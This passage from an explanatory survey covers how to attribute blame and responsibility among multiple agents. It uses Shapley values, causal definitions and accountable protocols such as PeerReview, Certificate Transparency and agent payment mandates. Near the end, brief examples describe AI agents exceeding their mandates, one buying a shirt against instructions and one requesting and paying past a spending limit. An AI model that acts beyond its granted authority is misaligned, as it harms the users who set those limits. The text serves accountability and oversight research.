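Together the fishermen could have saved the fish, so Friedenberg and Halpern measure the group's blame before they divide it. They compare the situation that the group was in, $E_1$, with other situations $E_2$ that it could have brought about by coordinating. Each situation assigns probabilities to what may happen. If $\delta$ is the amount by which $E_2$ would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome (or 0 if it would not have lowered it), the blameworthiness of group $G$ is the highest value, over all the alternatives, of

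$$\delta\times\frac{N-\max\bigl(c(G,E_2)-c(G,E_1),\,0\bigr)}{N}$$

The cost $c(G,E)$ covers the work of coordinating and the actions that follow, and $N$ again determines how much costs matter. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit on catches, or installed sensors to record them. These alternatives count even if no fisherman wanted them. If the fishermen had no common language, the cost of coordinating would have been so high that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. The group's blameworthiness is high if they could have imposed an effective fine at low cost.

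The same approach works for the two skipped checks, where neither agent is blameworthy alone if each is certain that the other will skip. With $N = 10$ and a coordination cost of 2, the pair's blameworthiness is 0.8. Two programs that already exchange messages can usually coordinate more easily than 100 fishermen, so the difficulty of coordinating is a weaker excuse for them.

To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time in a random order, and that we note how much each adds to the group's blameworthiness when it joins. An agent's share is its average addition over all possible orders:

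$$\beta_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $v(S)$ is the blameworthiness of group $S$, and the sum runs over every group that does not contain agent $i$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the skipped-checks example, whichever agent joins first adds nothing and the other adds 0.8, so each has a share of 0.4. If the fishermen are all alike, each gets a hundredth of the group's blame, which is at most 0.01. These shares are still tiny, but they now add up to the group's blame.

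Three properties single out the Shapley value:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the agents does not change what each one gets.
- *Strong monotonicity*: an agent's share does not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that no other rule has all three properties, so anyone who objects to the division must give up at least one. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject efficiency. Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be credited to each in a fixed amount.

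The shares also depend on whose beliefs and costs go into the formula. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five thought each of the other six was 60 per cent likely to vote yes. She also thought that any $n$ members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by $5n$ percentage points, at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost a further 2,000. The committee's blameworthiness is then 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would be 0.120. If she had instead thought pressure added only $3n$ points, the committee's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise from 0.073 to 0.079 because her vote would have mattered more.

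Efficiency holds only if every share is calculated from the same beliefs and costs. If the logistics firm and the restaurant owner each use their own agent's beliefs, the shares may add up to more or less than the total blame.

Courts sometimes hold defendants jointly and severally liable instead of dividing responsibility in this way. The injured party can then recover the full damages from any one defendant, who must try to recover some of the money from the others. This would suit the restaurant owner, who would not have to work out anyone's share, but the companies would still need to agree on shares among themselves.

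### Two cars at a snowy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value directly to the probability of a bad outcome. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, and they will crash unless at least one stops. Neither car brakes, but if they had, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

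For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if the members had behaved as they did and the other cars had done their best to avoid it:

| Cars that behave as they did | Cars that brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 1 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 | 0.2 |
| None | Both | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Each car's responsibility is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

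$$\text{car 1:}\quad \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64$$

$$\text{car 2:}\quad \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24$$

The total is 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is due to the snow. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each would have a responsibility of 0. The measure therefore divides avoidable risk, but someone still has to decide how to use it to split a repair bill.

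Both cars did the same thing, but car 1's responsibility is more than twice car 2's because braking would have been more likely to work for car 1. Mu and Najib find this reasonable. They suggest imagining that car 2 could stop with certainty, in which case it seems natural to hold car 2 more responsible. The same calculation then gives car 2 a responsibility of 0.6 and car 1 0.4.

Assigning responsibility according to the power to prevent harm creates a bad incentive. The owner of car 2 could reduce the car's responsibility from 0.6 to 0.24 by letting its tyres wear out. A logistics firm could reduce its agent's share by using a model too weak to notice a wrong date.

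The remedy is to include earlier decisions in the analysis. Suppose the owner of car 2 could have fitted tyres that would have stopped it with certainty. If we treat the car and its owner as one player, the best alternative was to fit the tyres and then brake, so their joint responsibility is 0.6 even though the car had little chance of stopping on the day. For the logistics firm, the analysis would include the firm's choice of model as well as its agent's choice of carrier.

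Mu and Najib also consider agents that anticipate their share of responsibility. Such an agent maximises its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its responsibility, where $\lambda$ is a weight set by the designer. If $\lambda$ is too low, cars will still choose to save time. The mathematics does not determine the right value, so the designer has to make another judgement.

### Teams that act over many steps

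Each car makes one decision, whereas an early step in a delivery can limit other agents' later options. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare several rules for dividing blame in this kind of problem in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Their model is a stochastic game in which the team earns a single reward. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in every state.

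The team's loss, $\Delta$, is the expected total reward under the best possible joint policy minus the expected total under the policies that the agents actually follow. For a group $S$, $\Delta_S$ is how much of this loss the group could recover by changing its policies while everyone else carried on as before. Triantafyllou and colleagues then define properties that a rule might have, including these:

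- *Validity*: the total blame does not exceed the loss.
- *Efficiency*: the total blame equals the loss.
- *Rationality*: the combined blame of any group $S$ does not exceed $\Delta_S$.
- *Performance monotonicity*: an agent's blame does not rise when it adopts a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do.
- *Blackstone consistency*: an agent does not get more blame merely because the investigator is unsure of the agents' policies.

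The last of these names refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer.

The Shapley value is efficient but lacks performance monotonicity. The following story, adapted from a small game in one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' proofs, illustrates why. Two agents find a fault in a shared program, and each can leave it, patch it or repair it. The team earns 2 if at least one agent repairs the fault and neither patches it. It earns 0.9 if either agent patches it, because a patch gets in the way of a proper repair. It earns nothing if both leave the fault alone.

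Suppose both agents leave the fault alone. The loss is 2, and either agent could have avoided all of it by making the repair, so the Shapley value gives each a blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 patches the fault instead. The team earns 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer reduce the loss, because the patch would block its repair, so all the blame goes to agent 1. Agent 1's blame therefore rises from 1 to 1.1, even though its patch helped the team. An agent minimising its blame would leave the fault alone.

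Other efficient rules have the same problem. When both agents leave the fault, they are in identical positions, so any symmetric and efficient rule must give each a blame of 1. After the patch, agent 2 cannot contribute anything to any group. If it gets no blame, an efficient rule must again raise agent 1's blame to 1.1. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no rule can combine efficiency, symmetry, performance monotonicity and zero blame for agents that make no difference.

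The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used to measure voting power, is similar to the Shapley value. It averages what an agent adds to each possible group of the others, weighting the groups equally, while the Shapley value averages over all orders of joining. The two rules agree for two agents, but with three, the blame under the Banzhaf index can add up to more than the loss. Suppose three agents fail to repair a fault that any two of them could have repaired together, and the fault causes a loss of 6. Each agent makes a difference to two of the four possible groups of the others, those with exactly one member. Its blame is $(0+6+6+0)/4=3$, so the total is 9.

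Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation. For each group, it divides $\Delta_S$ equally among the members that make a difference to at least one group, then averages over all the groups. The table compares it with the other rules in these examples. Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have recovered alone, and max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as the rationality property allows.

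| Rule | Both leave the fault (loss 2) | Agent 1 patches it (loss 1.1) | Three agents, two needed for a repair (loss 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 | 2 each |
| Banzhaf index | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 | 3 each |
| Marginal contribution | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 | 0 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | Any split of 2 | 1.1 and 0 | 0 each |
| Average participation | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 | 1.14 each |

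Average participation never assigns more blame than the loss, and here it rewards agent 1 for the patch. However, it leaves about a third of the loss unassigned after the patch, and over 40 per cent with three agents. Its incentive is also not fully reliable, because Triantafyllou and colleagues guarantee it only when a change of policy does not change which agents matter. If the patch had earned the team 0.2 instead of 0.9, agent 1's blame would have risen from 1 to 1.2.

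Rationality is more restrictive than it sounds. In the three-agent case, each agent must get 0 blame because none could have repaired the fault alone. The fishermen would each get 0 too, because once all 100 are overfishing, at least 91 have to stop for the fish to survive, and so no individual could have recovered anything. Anyone who thinks the fishermen are to blame therefore has to reject rationality.

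Simulations matched the theory's predictions. In one, an agent moved across a grid with dangerous squares while a second agent could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent decided when to intervene by predicting what the first would do. A blame rule with good incentives should blame the second agent least when its predictions are correct. Marginal contribution and average participation met this condition, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. In another simulation, four agents had to coordinate their positions. Average participation assigned less total blame as success required more agents to cooperate, whereas the total under the Shapley value stayed the same.

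### When investigators can only estimate the policies

All these rules require knowing the agents' policies, but an investigator usually has to estimate them from recorded behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested what happens when the estimates contain errors of a known maximum size. When they applied the Shapley value to a single best estimate, at least one agent typically received too much blame, and the excess grew with the error.

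One correction is to assume the joint policy that is best for the team among those consistent with the evidence. This keeps the total blame at or below the true loss, though an individual agent may still get too much. To achieve Blackstone consistency, the investigator must instead find the lowest blame consistent with the evidence for each agent separately. In the simulations, this never blamed any agent too much, but the total blame shrank as the uncertainty grew. With four agents, it took about 92 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary Shapley value.

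When each rule was made Blackstone-consistent, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more total blame. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the errors were fairly small.

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that blaming agents too little also does harm because it weakens their incentive to behave well. The problem could be worse for software agents, since the operator often controls the evidence. If a logistics firm keeps poor logs, more policies are consistent with the record, and its agent would then get the benefit of the doubt under Blackstone consistency. A contract could avoid this by requiring certain logs and specifying an unfavourable conclusion if they are missing.

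### When each agent sees only part of the situation

The buyer agent cannot see the carrier's timetable, and the booking agent cannot see the restaurant's bank balance. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses a model that allows for this, the Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives its own observations and acts on what it has retained from them, called its information state. The paper examines a particular failed run instead of expected losses, and uses actual causes, as Halpern and Pearl tried to define them, instead of the Shapley value.

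Causes become harder to identify when agents react to one another. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons the drink without the antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

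The 2022 paper avoids this result by requiring the set of actions changed or held fixed in the imagined run to be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not part of the cause. The definition also counts an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run, because an agent with different information would in effect be facing a different decision.

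A second problem is that having a backup plan can reduce an agent's measured responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have done so a minute later if it had still been clean. To save the victim we have to change two actions, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2, compared with 1 if there were no backup plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that do not count an agent's own backup actions in its favour, so the assassin gets 1 either way. Similarly, a booking agent should not be held less responsible for a mistake because it was ready to make the same mistake again.

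These details can greatly change how much responsibility each agent is assigned. In simulated card games between two teams of two, the researchers corrected the older definitions for such problems and recalculated the losing players' responsibility. The largest combined change for the two players was between 0.5 and 1.12, depending on the measure, on a scale where each player's responsibility ranges from 0 to 1. One five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 different minimal sets of changes that would have let the team win, and which player had more responsibility depended on how the measure counted those sets.

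The experiments assumed that the investigators knew every policy and all the chance events in the game. Knowing only the probabilities of these events would not be enough to assign blame. Suppose two carriers are each late with one delivery in ten, and the chosen one was late on Friday. If bad weather causes all their delays, the other carrier would have been late too. If the delays come from independent breakdowns, the other would probably have been on time. Both explanations fit each carrier's record, but the choice of carrier mattered only under the second.

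### The cost of considering every group

To find one agent's share of the blame as an exact Shapley value, an algorithm has to consider all $2^{n-1}$ groups of the other agents, which is 512 groups for ten agents and about 537 million for thirty. For each group, Mu and Najib's method also requires calculating how well the remaining agents could have avoided the outcome.

They show that a model checker can nevertheless verify statements about responsibility, such as "car 1's degree is at most 0.7", in polynomial space. They prove the same bound for finding stable strategies for agents that weigh reward against responsibility, if the outcome is reaching a certain state or always avoiding one. The bound is on memory. The algorithm can discard each group after adding that group's contribution, but it still has to go through them all. Baier and colleagues also use the Shapley value to divide responsibility,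 so although they can quickly test whether a given group is responsible, there are still exponentially many groups to go through.

An investigator can estimate each agent's share of the loss by averaging over 10,000 random orders in which the agents could join, instead of every possible order. The standard error of each share is then at most 0.5 per cent of the total loss. For thirty agents, this takes at most 300,000 group calculations, compared with about a billion for the full calculation.

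*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) addresses the corresponding problem for actual causes, where the long list consists of sets of changed actions. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries changes at random and spends more time on those that look promising. When the search finds a set of changes that reverses the outcome, it skips larger sets containing those changes, since they can't be minimal.

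They tested the method on three card games and considered at most four changed actions at a time. In a ten-round version of Euchre, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated moves, whereas an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. In ten-round Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. The method was less dependable in the longest game, a thirteen-round version of Goofspiel, where it matched or exceeded the known minimum degrees in 96 per cent of runs.

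These savings assume that the investigator knows the chance events that affected the run. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer them, they averaged the results over ten plausible versions. In more than 75 per cent of runs, this put every player's degree of responsibility within 0.25 of the correct value. That is a wide margin for deciding how much each party pays, and more computing would not always narrow it, because the record may not contain enough information.

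### Choosing a rule

Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best. A company that needs to recover a whole loss from its suppliers will want efficiency. A designer who uses blame to train agents has more reason to require performance monotonicity, since without it an agent can learn to leave a fault alone. Choosing among these properties depends on what blame is for, which is a question of values that can't be settled by proof.

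A company that has chosen a rule for dividing blame still needs a standard of good conduct before it can calculate each agent's share. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a collision between a driver who ran a stop sign and one who obeyed every rule. The first driver could not have avoided the collision, but the second would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure based only on outcomes therefore gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. If the booking agent could have met the deadline only by bribing a dispatcher, the same measure would blame it for not paying the bribe, unless someone had excluded bribery from the agent's options or given it a large penalty.

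To divide the blame for the missing chairs, the three companies would need:

- *Every agent's policy*. Each company could estimate its own agent's policy from test orders, but the others would have to trust the tests or repeat them.
- *A causal model* of the delivery that all three accept.
- *An agreed standard of good conduct*, which determines the alternatives open to each agent, what they would have cost and how much the costs count.

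Tests and better records can improve the policies and the causal model. The companies have to negotiate the standard, and they are more likely to agree on it before the first order than after a failed delivery, when each can work out which version reduces its own share of the blame.

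## Protocols that leave evidence of who misbehaved

A protocol can supply such a standard before the first order by prescribing what each participant may send and when. A message outside those rules is a deviation, whoever benefits from it. Security researchers use this to design interactions in which nobody can cause a particular kind of harm without leaving proof. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, contrast this approach with preventive security, which makes the harm impossible under certain assumptions, such as that most participants are honest. An accountable protocol may allow the harm, but it guarantees that someone can identify a culprit afterwards. Accountability often needs weaker assumptions, and designers can also add it as a backup in case the preventive assumptions fail.

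### Signed logs and witnesses

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a general system of this kind for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to different organisations. Each node has a key for signing messages and keeps a log of everything its program receives and sends. Log entry $k$ consists of a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ (such as "sent") and the content $c_k$. The node also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on this entry and on the previous hash:

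$$h_k = H\bigl(h_{k-1}\,\|\,s_k\,\|\,t_k\,\|\,H(c_k)\bigr)$$

Here $\|$ joins pieces of text, and $H$ is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash. With each message, the node sends a signed copy of its latest sequence number and hash, which commits it to its whole history up to that point. If the booking agent later deletes a line from its log, the log no longer produces the hash the agent signed, and anyone who holds the signature can prove the tampering. The recipient must log each message and return a signed acknowledgement, so neither side can deny the exchange or invent one.

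A node might still try to keep two logs. Suppose a carrier with room for ten pallets promises eight places to the booking agent and five to another customer, and keeps a separate log for each. Both logs look correct on their own. PeerReview therefore gives every node a set of witnesses, other nodes that check it. Everyone who receives a signed hash from the carrier forwards it to the carrier's witnesses. The witnesses then demand a single log that matches all the hashes, which the carrier can't produce.

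The witnesses also check the log's contents by feeding the logged inputs to a reference implementation, a copy of the program that the node is supposed to run, and comparing its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference exposes the node, and others can confirm the result by repeating the calculation. A node that does not answer may be faulty or may have a slow connection, so the other nodes only suspect it until it answers.

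Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, all correct nodes eventually expose or permanently suspect either that node or a faulty accomplice. A single such violation is enough, whereas reputation systems such as EigenTrust usually detect only repeated misbehaviour, and a group of lying nodes can use them to denounce an honest node.

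The guarantee requires every faulty node to have at least one correct witness. In a network of 1,000 nodes where up to 100 may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses. If we accept a 0.1 per cent chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, the formula in the paper gives 6 witnesses per node. With the full guarantee, traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits PeerReview to networks of a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small risk like this allows much larger networks.

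PeerReview cannot check whether a node reports the outside world truthfully. A weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, and a carrier can report a breakdown that never happened. It also cannot expose misbehavior between two faulty nodes that never affects a correct one. It detects a fault only after the fault has harmed someone, and Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this is not enough where the harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money.

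The biggest obstacle for language-model agents is that the checked program must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. According to Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi's *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation*, extensions of PeerReview also cover programs that make random choices. But the logistics firm would still have to let the witnesses run its model and show them a log that includes other customers' orders.

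As with model checking, it is more practical to leave the language model out of the check. In PeerReview, witnesses already replay some functions and ignore others, such as a user interface. The log would record the model's output as another input, and the witnesses would replay only the surrounding software. They could prove that this software released a payment without the required confirmation, but they could not fault the model's choice of carrier.

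### A fair and complete judge

In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) define accountability in terms of a judge, a procedure that reads the evidence and states a verdict. The judge must be fair, meaning it never blames a participant who followed the protocol. A judge that never blames anyone would be fair, so the judge must also be complete, meaning it must blame someone whenever something goes wrong for which the protocol is meant to provide accountability.

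Some deviations are harmless and others can't be observed, so completeness can't mean blaming everyone who deviated. Kuesters and colleagues therefore let the protocol's designer specify, for each kind of failure, which verdicts are precise enough. They applied their definition to protocols for voting, auctions and signing contracts. They found that one of these protocols was unusable in practice and proposed a repair.

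How precise a verdict can be depends on the evidence. Suppose the buyer agent sends the delivery date both to the booking agent and to a judge, and the booking agent has to forward to the judge what it received. The judge gets "Friday" from the buyer agent and "Monday" from the booking agent. Either the booking agent altered the date or the buyer agent sent two different ones. Writing $\text{dis}(x)$ for "$x$ is dishonest", as Graf and colleagues do, the most that a fair judge can conclude is

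$$\text{dis}(\text{buyer agent})\ \vee\ \text{dis}(\text{booking agent})$$

This identifies a group with at least one culprit. Individual accountability, the strongest level, requires a verdict that names a specific culprit. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, show that signatures solve this problem. If the buyer agent must sign the date and the booking agent must forward the signature, two different signed dates prove that the buyer agent sent both.

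Graf and colleagues also distinguish judges by the information they can use. A public judge uses only public information, so anyone can reproduce its verdict. A local judge belongs to one participant and can also use that participant's private data. In an electronic election, for example, Alice knows that she submitted a ballot and can see that it is missing from the public list. But others may not be convinced by her verdict, because she could be lying about having submitted the ballot.

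### When a deviation is a cause

Künnemann and colleagues replace the designer's list of acceptable verdicts with a general rule that the judge must name exactly the parties whose deviation caused the violation. *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between deviating and causing with the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a passenger plane, which goes into a dive. He broke the rules for pilots, but the plane dived because the maintenance crew had broken their own rules by not replacing a part.

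In Künnemann and colleagues' definition, the deviation of a set of parties $S$ is a cause of a violation if it meets three conditions:

1. The violation occurred, and the parties in $S$ deviated.
2. The same violation would still have occurred if all the other deviating parties had followed the protocol.
3. No smaller set within $S$ meets the first two conditions.

Suppose it takes two shares to reconstruct a secret, and A and B both publish theirs. A's deviation alone would have revealed nothing, so $\{A\}$ fails the second condition, but $\{A,B\}$ meets all three. If C also deviated in some irrelevant way, the third condition excludes C. If A and C together expose a different secret in another session, $\{A,C\}$ is a second, independent cause.

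Unlike the but-for test, this definition counts a deviation as a cause if it is enough to produce the outcome by itself. It therefore counts each of the two skipped checks as a separate cause, without the extra hypothetical changes that Halpern and Pearl needed.

The correct verdict is the collection of all such minimal sets. For a trace $t$ and a security goal $\varphi$, we can write it as follows if $t$ violates $\varphi$:

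$$V(t)=\bigl\{\,S \;:\; S\text{ is minimal such that } \exists t'\; \bigl(r(t,t')\,\wedge\,\text{corrupted}(t')=S\,\wedge\,t'\text{ violates }\varphi\bigr)\bigr\}$$

If $t$ does not violate $\varphi$, the verdict is empty. The trace $t'$ is an imagined run in which only the parties in $S$ are corrupted, meaning an adversary controls them and they may deviate from the protocol. The relation $r$ determines which imagined runs are similar enough to the real one to count, and it excludes any run that corrupts a party who was honest in the real one.

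A verdict function computes a verdict from the available evidence. A protocol provides accountability for $\varphi$ if its verdict function returns $V(t)$ for every trace $t$ that the protocol allows, including those in which the culprits try to hide. The judge must therefore reach the same verdict as someone who saw the whole trace, even if it sees only a log.

### Two doctors and a chief of medicine

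Künnemann and colleagues apply this to a hospital that lets doctors open any patient's records, because refusing access could be dangerous in an emergency. Doctors must sign each request they make, and a trusted monitor logs it. The security goal is that nobody makes an exceptional request, such as one for another doctor's patient.

Suppose doctors $D_1$ and $D_2$ each make an exceptional request. Either request alone violates the goal, so the correct verdict is $\{\{D_1\},\{D_2\}\}$, which means there are two independent causes. The verdict function only has to list everyone who signed such a request in the log. A third doctor, whom the adversary also controls but who signs nothing, should not appear in the verdict. Any doctor could violate the goal alone, so keeping the third doctor out of the verdict requires $r$ to exclude imagined runs in which that doctor signs a request.

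Suppose there is a second way to make an exceptional request, in which a doctor signs it and the chief of medicine, $C$, approves it. $D_1$ and $C$ collude and open a patient's records this way. The natural verdict is $\{\{D_1,C\}\}$. But $D_1$ could have used the first method, which needs no approval. If $r$ accepts every run whose corrupted parties were also corrupted in the real one, it accepts a run in which $D_1$ acts alone. The set $\{D_1\}$ is then sufficient, so $\{D_1,C\}$ is no longer minimal. The verdict shrinks to $\{\{D_1\}\}$, and $C$ escapes blame despite having approved the request.

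To prevent this, Künnemann and colleagues require the monitor to take the same path through its program in the imagined run as in the real one. Another option, taken from criminal law, is for a judge to compare only violations of the same kind. For example, lawyers may distinguish death by shooting from death by poisoning if someone shot the victim before the poison took effect. But deciding which violations are of the same kind takes intuition. Researchers have not agreed on a single right relation, so a company that calls its protocol accountable should also state which $r$ it means.

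### What computers have verified

Proving accountability requires comparing each trace with imagined alternatives. Künnemann and colleagues show how to break this proof into separate properties, most of which concern one trace at a time. Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, can then check them. For a hospital with one doctor, it has to verify, among other things, that nobody can violate the goal without the doctor's signing key, and that the log blames the doctor only if the adversary has that key. Any counterexample Tamarin finds to one of these properties is an attack on accountability.

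Their case studies required between 7 and 31 properties each:

| Case study | Result | Properties | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded message, unsigned | Attack | 16 | 395 |
| Forwarded message, signed | Verified | 8 | 112 |
| Certificate Transparency, earlier model | Verified | 31 | 41 |
| Certificate Transparency, extended model | Verified | 21 | 50 |
| OCSP stapling, trusted responder | Verified | 7 | 945 |
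| OCSP stapling, untrusted responder | Attack | 7 | 12 |
| Hospital monitor, first design | Attack | 17 | 5 |
| Hospital monitor, corrected | Verified | 17 | 3 |
| Three puzzles about causation | Verified | 16 each | 1 to 13 |
| Accountable Algorithms, two repairs | Verified | 27 each | 5,792 and 2,047 |

With OCSP stapling, a website attaches a recent signed statement that its certificate is still valid. An attack is possible if the responder that signs these statements can lie.

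Künnemann and colleagues introduced the flaws in the hospital monitor by accident. Their first design let an attacker pass off one kind of message as another, or attach the chief's approval to a different request. Such errors are easy to make even in a protocol with three participants, which is a good reason to verify an agent payment system before using it.

Accountable Algorithms, by Joshua Kroll, is closer to what companies might want from software agents. An authority, such as a tax office, applies a secret policy to each person's data and publishes cryptographic proofs that it applied the same policy to everyone. Earlier work found that anyone could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Künnemann and colleagues repaired the protocol by adding signatures and having each person commit to their data before the calculation, then verified two versions of the repaired protocol. Anyone,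 including a newspaper, can act as the judge, but the judge needs an independent way to find out whether a result was correct.

The authority can still stall, and delay is difficult to prove in general, as it was for PeerReview. In consensus protocols, many computers, called nodes, maintain one shared record. If two honest nodes end up with conflicting records, earlier methods can produce a certificate of guilt against a substantial fraction of the nodes. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) begins a systematic study of the corresponding guarantee for protocols that stop making progress. Such a proof has to rule out an innocent network delay, so it needs some assumption about how reliable the network is.

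The 2018 method also required the verdict function to list every party that could be blamed, so it did not work for open systems, which agents can join and leave. Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants (Full Version)*, replace the names with variables. A test might have the form "authority $x$ signed a false certificate", and the verdict includes every $x$ for which this is true. They built the method into Tamarin and applied it to eight case studies, including electronic voting and mixnets, which are chains of servers that shuffle messages to hide their senders. For one mixnet with four servers, the older method needed 149 properties and the new one needed 7. With five servers, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one finished after about 37 hours.

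### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is an accountability protocol that all major browsers support. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached a real website, such as a bank's. Hundreds of certificate authorities can issue them, and a false one lets an attacker impersonate the bank. The protocol requires authorities to publish their certificates in public logs that permit additions but no changes or deletions. A log returns a signed promise to include each submitted certificate, usually within 24 hours, and most major browsers require promises from at least two logs. Monitors search the logs for certificates that a website's owner did not order. The logs revealed several false certificates from the authority Symantec.

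*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026), the most detailed analysis so far, shows that Certificate Transparency can identify the authorities responsible for a false certificate if the monitor and the logs are honest. But a dishonest log can promise to include the certificate and then leave it out, so that the monitor finds nothing and nobody is blamed.

Chrome partly remedies this by letting users opt in to sending Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they encounter, which Google checks against the logs. A promise without a matching entry after the deadline is evidence against the log. Treitz shows that this auditing removes the need to trust the logs, but not the need to trust the monitor. It also reveals part of the users' browsing history to Google. Gossiping, a rival proposal in which participants compare the versions of a log they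 have seen, still requires trust in the logs. It can reveal a log that shows different people different contents, but not one that omits the certificate from every version.

All of this holds only for certificates that somebody checks. The monitor also has to learn from the website's owner which certificates are genuine, because a false certificate looks like any other in the log. Someone auditing a buyer agent would similarly have to learn from the restaurant owner which orders were wanted.

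### Signed mandates, delegations and actions

Shen and colleagues explain that the signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) limit what an agent may spend on a user's behalf. In the first version, from September 2025, a user who is present signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions in advance. In the case of the shirt that an agent bought against its instructions, a retailer that required a mandate would have found none.

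Suppose the restaurant owner signs a mandate for forty chairs at no more than 2,000 dollars, and the payment agent must reject anything above the limit. The buyer agent requests 2,400 dollars and the payment agent pays. The mandate, the signed request and the payment record together prove that both agents deviated. Neither deviation was sufficient alone, since an honest payment agent would have refused and an honest buyer agent would not have asked. The correct verdict is therefore {{buyer agent, payment agent}}. If the payment agent could also send money without a request, the choice of $r$ would matter again, because a loose relation would put all the blame on the payment agent.

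*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) covers authority beyond purchases. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It adds a signed delegation token that links a user's identity to an agent's and specifies what the agent may do. The booking agent could use the token to verify that the buyer agent acts for the restaurant owner and to check the limits of its authority, but the token does not prove what the buyer agent then did.

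Signed requests provide evidence of the action itself. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, shopping agents sign the requests they send to a merchant's website. The merchant can check that a request comes from a Visa-approved agent and is not a replay of an old one. If the merchant keeps the signed request, the agent's operator will find it hard to deny having sent it.

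Inside a company, software can also check each action against the rules before the agent carries it out. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) expresses budgets, permissions and required approvals as conditions that a program can evaluate. An agent that delegates can pass on its restrictions or tighten them, but not loosen them. In the paper's evaluation, the software intervened on 94.8 per cent of policy violations, while agents still completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. The software also records who started the task, which authority the agent used and which policy allowed the action. This record helps the company audit its own agents, but to convince an outsider it would also need protection against later changes, such as PeerReview's chain of signed hashes.

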